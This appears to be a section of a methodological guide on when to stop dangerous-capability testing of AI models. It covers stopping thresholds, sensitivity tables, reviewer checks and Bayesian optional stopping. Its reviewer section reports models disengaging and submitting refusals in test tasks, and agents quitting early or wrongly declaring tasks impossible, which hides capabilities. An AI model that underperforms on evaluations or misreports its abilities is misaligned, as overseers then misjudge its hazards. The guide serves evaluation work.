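Every input to the calculation is an estimate, and experts can disagree about some of them by a factor of ten. Before acting on a decision to stop, an evaluator should find out how much each input would have to change to reverse that decision.

### Changing the release loss

The running example stops after six null results. The table repeats the calculation for different values of L and keeps the other inputs fixed.

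| L | Default act at p = 2% | Most rounds, myopic rule | Most rounds, non-myopic rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Release | 0 | 0 |
| $1 billion | Release | 6 | 6 |
| $10 billion | Restrict | 0 | 12 |
| $100 billion | Restrict | 0 | 18 |

Under the non-myopic rule, each tenfold increase in L adds about 6.5 rounds, or ln(10) / ln(1/0.7). This is because the increase divides the stopping threshold, c/(dL), by ten, while each null result multiplies the odds of the hazard by 0.7. Doubling L or halving c adds about two rounds.

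The myopic column is misleading at the higher values. At $10 billion the default has changed to restriction, so a single round looks worthless, although the full plan of up to 12 rounds has a net gain of $34.4 million. A sensitivity check that used only the myopic rule would give no rounds, then six, then none again as the stakes rise, which could suggest that higher stakes make testing pointless.

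To show what a wrong L would cost, the next table gives the expected total loss, in millions of dollars, from testing and from any hazard that testing misses. In every case the developer releases the model if all the rounds are null.

| True L | No rounds | Up to 6 rounds | Up to 12 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 2.0 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| $1 billion | 20.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| $10 billion | 200.0 | 29.5 | 14.6 |

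Planning six rounds when the stakes justify 12 loses $14.9 million, whereas planning 12 when six would be enough wastes $3.8 million. An evaluator who is unsure which of two values of L to use should therefore lean towards the higher one.

If the three values of L are equally likely, the right figure is their mean, $3.7 billion, because expected loss is proportional to L. The mean gives a limit of nine rounds and an expected total loss of $11.9 million. The middle value would give a limit of six rounds.

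*Value of Information* describes a way to decide which input to research further. The expected value of partial perfect information is the expected fall in loss from learning one input exactly. An evaluator who could learn L before testing would choose the best plan in each row, for an average loss of $8.3 million. Learning L is worth up to $3.6 million, more than the cost of three rounds of testing. The same calculation for d and p would show which estimate to improve first.

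### Changing the hit rate

The hit rate affects the number of rounds in a less orderly way. With L back at $1 billion:

| Hit rate, d | Null results before stopping | p when testing stops | Expected loss from release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0 | 2.00% | $20.0 million |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.97% | $9.7 million |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.43% | $4.3 million |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.24% | $2.4 million |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.13% | $1.3 million |
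| 0.9 | 2 | 0.02% | $0.2 million |

The number of rounds alone is a poor measure of safety. Seven rounds at a hit rate of 0.1 leave more than seven times the hazard probability that three rounds at 0.6 leave. An evaluator with a weak method stops because another round is poor value, whether or not the hazard has become unlikely. Outsiders who don't know d therefore learn little from the announcement that "seven rounds of testing found nothing".

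Overestimating d causes most of its harm after testing ends. Suppose the evaluator believes d is 0.6 when it is really 0.1. Testing stops after three null results instead of seven, which forgoes a net gain of only about $1 million. But the evaluator also records p as 0.13% when it should be 1.47%. If someone then offers a different method with a hit rate of 0.3, it will really be worth $4.4 million but appear to be worth $0.4 million, so the evaluator will turn it down at a price of $1 million.

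### Working backwards from a decision

Many organisations will stop testing without having calculated anything. A reviewer can still ask what the inputs would have to be for the decision to be right. When release is the default and there are no false alarms, the reviewer can rearrange the stopping threshold, p < c/(dL), to get a limit on L:

L < c / (pd)

Suppose a team in the running example stops after two null results, when p is 0.99%. Stopping is right if L is below $337 million, about a third of the stated figure. If L is $1 billion, stopping is right only if p is already below 0.33%, which means the prior should have been below 0.68% instead of 2%. The reviewer then asks whether anyone on the team would defend either the lower L or the lower prior.

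The team might say that its hit rate, d, was different. Stopping after two rounds is right if d is below about 0.06 or above about 0.74. If d is above 0.74, p has fallen to about 0.14% or less, but if d is below 0.06, the method was hardly worth using and p is still about 1.8%.

Past decisions give both a lower and an upper limit for L. The team thought the second round was worth running when p was 1.41%, which makes sense only if L is above $237 million, so its behaviour fits an L between $237 million and $337 million. If the same team ran exactly six rounds on a similar model, it acted as if L were between $975 million and $1.39 billion, and a reviewer can ask what made the second model so much more dangerous.

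The reverse calculation also applies to a developer that restricts a model without testing it. At a prior of 20%, with the other inputs unchanged, L would have to be above about $170 trillion for no plan of rounds to be worthwhile. *The Loss of Control Playbook* puts even an engineered pandemic at $120 trillion, so hardly anyone would defend such a figure for a hacking ability. But the calculation assumes up to 46 independent rounds, and the developer could reasonably reply that it doesn't have 46 different ways of looking for the ability. The argument would then be about d, which is the right input to argue about.

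### What a reviewer should look for

Some errors leave the arithmetic intact and spoil what goes into it.

| Error | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs changed after results | Estimates of p, d or L have later dates than the results, or the new p doesn't follow from the old one by Bayes' rule |
| Near-successes recorded as nulls | Transcripts of failed attempts contain partial progress, refusals or unused budget |
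| Repeated methods counted as new ones | Successive rounds share a scaffold, a token cap or a set of tasks, and their attempts fail at the same point |
| Acts that no result would change | The launch date was fixed before testing ended, or earlier discoveries changed nothing |

A small revision to an input can end testing. After two null results in the running example, the next round is worth $2.97 million. If someone then lowers L to $300 million, the round's value falls to $0.89 million and the team stops. The revision could be honest, for example if a rival has just released an equally capable model. A reviewer can ask whether the team would have made the same change if the second round had found something. Dated records make this easier to answer. AISI's optstop software logs every stopping decision with its reason, and an evaluator could log each input the same way.

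Recording each round as only a success or a failure discards the evidence from near-successes. Suppose a round on a hazardous model shows the hazard 30% of the time, comes close 40% of the time and shows nothing otherwise, while a harmless model comes close 5% of the time. A near-success then raises p from 2% to 14%, far above the break-even probability, and the developer should restrict the model. If the developer instead records the near-success as an ordinary null, p falls to 1.41% and the release goes ahead.

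Other apparent nulls come from attempts in which the model barely tried the task. In its transcript review, AISI found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly using the answer tool to submit refusals instead. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it had never attempted.

Agents also stop early. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns on each of 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in a JavaScript engine. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended 96.7% of its runs before the budget ran out, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro ended 92.7%. When the researchers' software prompted the agents to continue, the average number of capabilities they demonstrated, out of 16 per task, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo.

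An agent's own conclusion that something is impossible is also weak evidence. In the runs that Kang and colleagues compared, DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had recorded as impossible in its notes, and MiMo achieved 13.7%. A reviewer should therefore compare the tokens or turns each attempt used with the budget stated in the report.

However, continuing with the same method doesn't count as a new round. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. With the earlier method that either always finds the hazard or never does, p is still 1.41% after six null results, but an evaluator who treats them as independent will record 0.24%.

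The last error in the table reduces the value of every round. If the developer would act on a positive result only half the time, the first round is worth $3 million instead of $6 million, and the evaluator should stop after four null results instead of six. If the developer would act less than one time in six, even the first round is worth less than $1 million.

### Why stopping early does not bias the posterior

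Raiffa came to regard optional stopping as harmless, and a short calculation shows that he was right as long as the model is correct. Write x for the results so far. The probability of getting those results and then stopping is

P(x and stop | hazard) = P(x | hazard) × P(stop | x)

The expression for a harmless model has the same last factor, because the evaluator decides from x alone. The factor therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is the same whether or not the evaluator planned to stop there. It doesn't cancel if the decision depends on something that isn't in x, such as a worrying transcript that a tester saw and didn't record.

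Counting models leads to the same conclusion. Among 10,000 models like the one in the running example, 200 would be hazardous. If an evaluator quit early, after three null results, about 69 of the hazardous models would be released, along with all 9,800 harmless ones. The hazardous share of released models would be 0.70%, which equals the posterior the evaluator recorded. Quitting early releases more hazardous models, but the recorded probability is still accurate.

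Statisticians call this property calibration. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states it for any stopping rule: among tests that end with odds of, say, 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, the hypothesis is true ten times as often as it is false. But this is an average over cases drawn from the prior, so it holds in practice only if the prior fairly describes the cases evaluators meet.

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) uses simulations to show the effect of a poor prior. The simulations tested whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat, and in some of them sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. When de Heide and Grünwald drew the size of the effect from the prior, the odds were calibrated with and without early stopping. They then fixed the wheat's average height at 1.3 metres with the new fertiliser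 and 1 metre with the old. The stated odds were now slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with early stopping, when they were on average significantly too high.

A prior chosen for convenience is the most likely to cause trouble. de Heide and Grünwald suggest asking whether the person using the prior would bet on it. They asked several Bayesians who used one standard prior for testing to take a bet it implied, and most declined.

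The evaluator should ask the same question about the beta prior from the earlier example with 20 attempts. It gives a 2% chance that the model's success rate is at least one in ten, which may match what the evaluator believes. But it also gives only a 3.6% chance that the rate is below one in a thousand. An evaluator who thinks the model probably can't do the task at all would refuse to bet at those odds, and needs a prior with more weight near zero.

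Even a sound posterior doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated comparisons of two equally good versions of a product, using a flat prior. An analyst who checked constantly and stopped as soon as version B had a 95% probability of being better declared B the winner in 30% of the trials. An evaluator who has promised a regulator a 5% false-alarm rate therefore needs a stopping rule designed to meet that rate.

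Software that updates automatically relies on further assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* requires tasks to appear in random order and to be interchangeable within each group. If the easy tasks come first, stopping early will make the model's success rate look too high. In one of the paper's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. In elicitation rounds, evaluators usually break the random-order requirement on purpose by trying the most promising method first, so each round needs its own hit rate.

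### Checks after the event

Once the results are in, an evaluator can estimate what they were worth. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (Parsons and Bao, 2018) uses everything now known to compare the act chosen with the data to the one the decision-maker would have chosen without it. The retrospective value is the difference in expected loss between the two acts, which is zero if the data didn't change the choice. The ratio of this value to the EVSI calculated beforehand should average one.

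In the running example, the evaluator can learn very little from a single programme. The six-round plan has a 98.2% chance of finding nothing, which gives a ratio of zero, and a 1.8% chance of a discovery, which gives a ratio of about 57. A run of zeros therefore doesn't show that the testing was a waste. The ratio is steadier for the model that starts at 20%. The developer releases that model after 13 null results, and the retrospective value is $47.5 million against a forecast of $38.1 million. An error in L can easily go unnoticed because both figures use the same L.

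Comparing predicted with actual discovery rates is a more direct check on p and d, but it takes many models. In 100 programmes like the running example, the evaluator should expect 1.8 discoveries and has a 17% chance of making none. The chance of making none falls below 5% only after 169 programmes. An evaluator can learn faster by making the same kind of forecast for milder capabilities, which are found often enough to compare the rates with fewer models.

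The timing of discoveries also helps show whether the rounds are independent. If they are, and d is 0.3, about 34% of the hazards found in six rounds should first appear in round one and 6% in round six. If nearly all of them appear in round one, the later rounds are probably repeating it.

Hazards discovered after release are a check on the final posterior. Among 50 models released with p = 0.24%, there is an 11% chance that at least one is hazardous, so a single discovery could be bad luck. The chance of two or more is about 0.7%, so after a second discovery the evaluator should assume that the hit rate used in the calculation was too high.

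These comparisons need complete records. Schultzberg and Frånberg warn that a file containing only successful experiments pushes the estimated share of real effects towards 100%, and that adding more successful experiments doesn't help. They estimate that a reliable prior needs about 200 past experiments. Few elicitation teams will have that many, so records of programmes that found nothing are worth keeping.

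### Reopening the decision

A decision to stop applies only to the methods available at the time. After six null results in the running example, releasing the model has an expected loss of $2.4 million, so a new $1 million method is worth running if it would find at least 42% of the hazards that the old one missed. After release, the round no longer delays a launch, so it costs $500,000 and the threshold drops to 21%. But if half of the harm has already happened, testing can no longer prevent that half, and the threshold is back above 40%.

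Improvements of that size do occur. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Kang and colleagues got a similar gain without retraining. Their software restarts an agent from a summary when the agent keeps trying to stop, and records the agent's claims that something is impossible as unproven. On 21 of the tasks, MiMo reached 32.4% of the capabilities in at least one of three runs when it stopped by itself, 53.3% with prompts to continue and ordinary summaries, and 67.0% with the new software.

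Better methods can also raise p, because customers get them too. In the running example, the written hazard statement refers to ordinary agent software, and the 0.24% applies to the software available at the time. If an upgrade creates a 1% chance that a previously harmless model fits the description, p rises to about 1.2%. At the old hit rate and cost, that justifies up to four more rounds.

An evaluator can state in the original decision when to reopen it. For the lighter evaluations in the European Commission's Code of Practice, companies define trigger points based on factors such as elapsed time, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, and the tools it can use. For elicitation, a developer could add a trigger for when a published method succeeds on planted capabilities that the original rounds missed.
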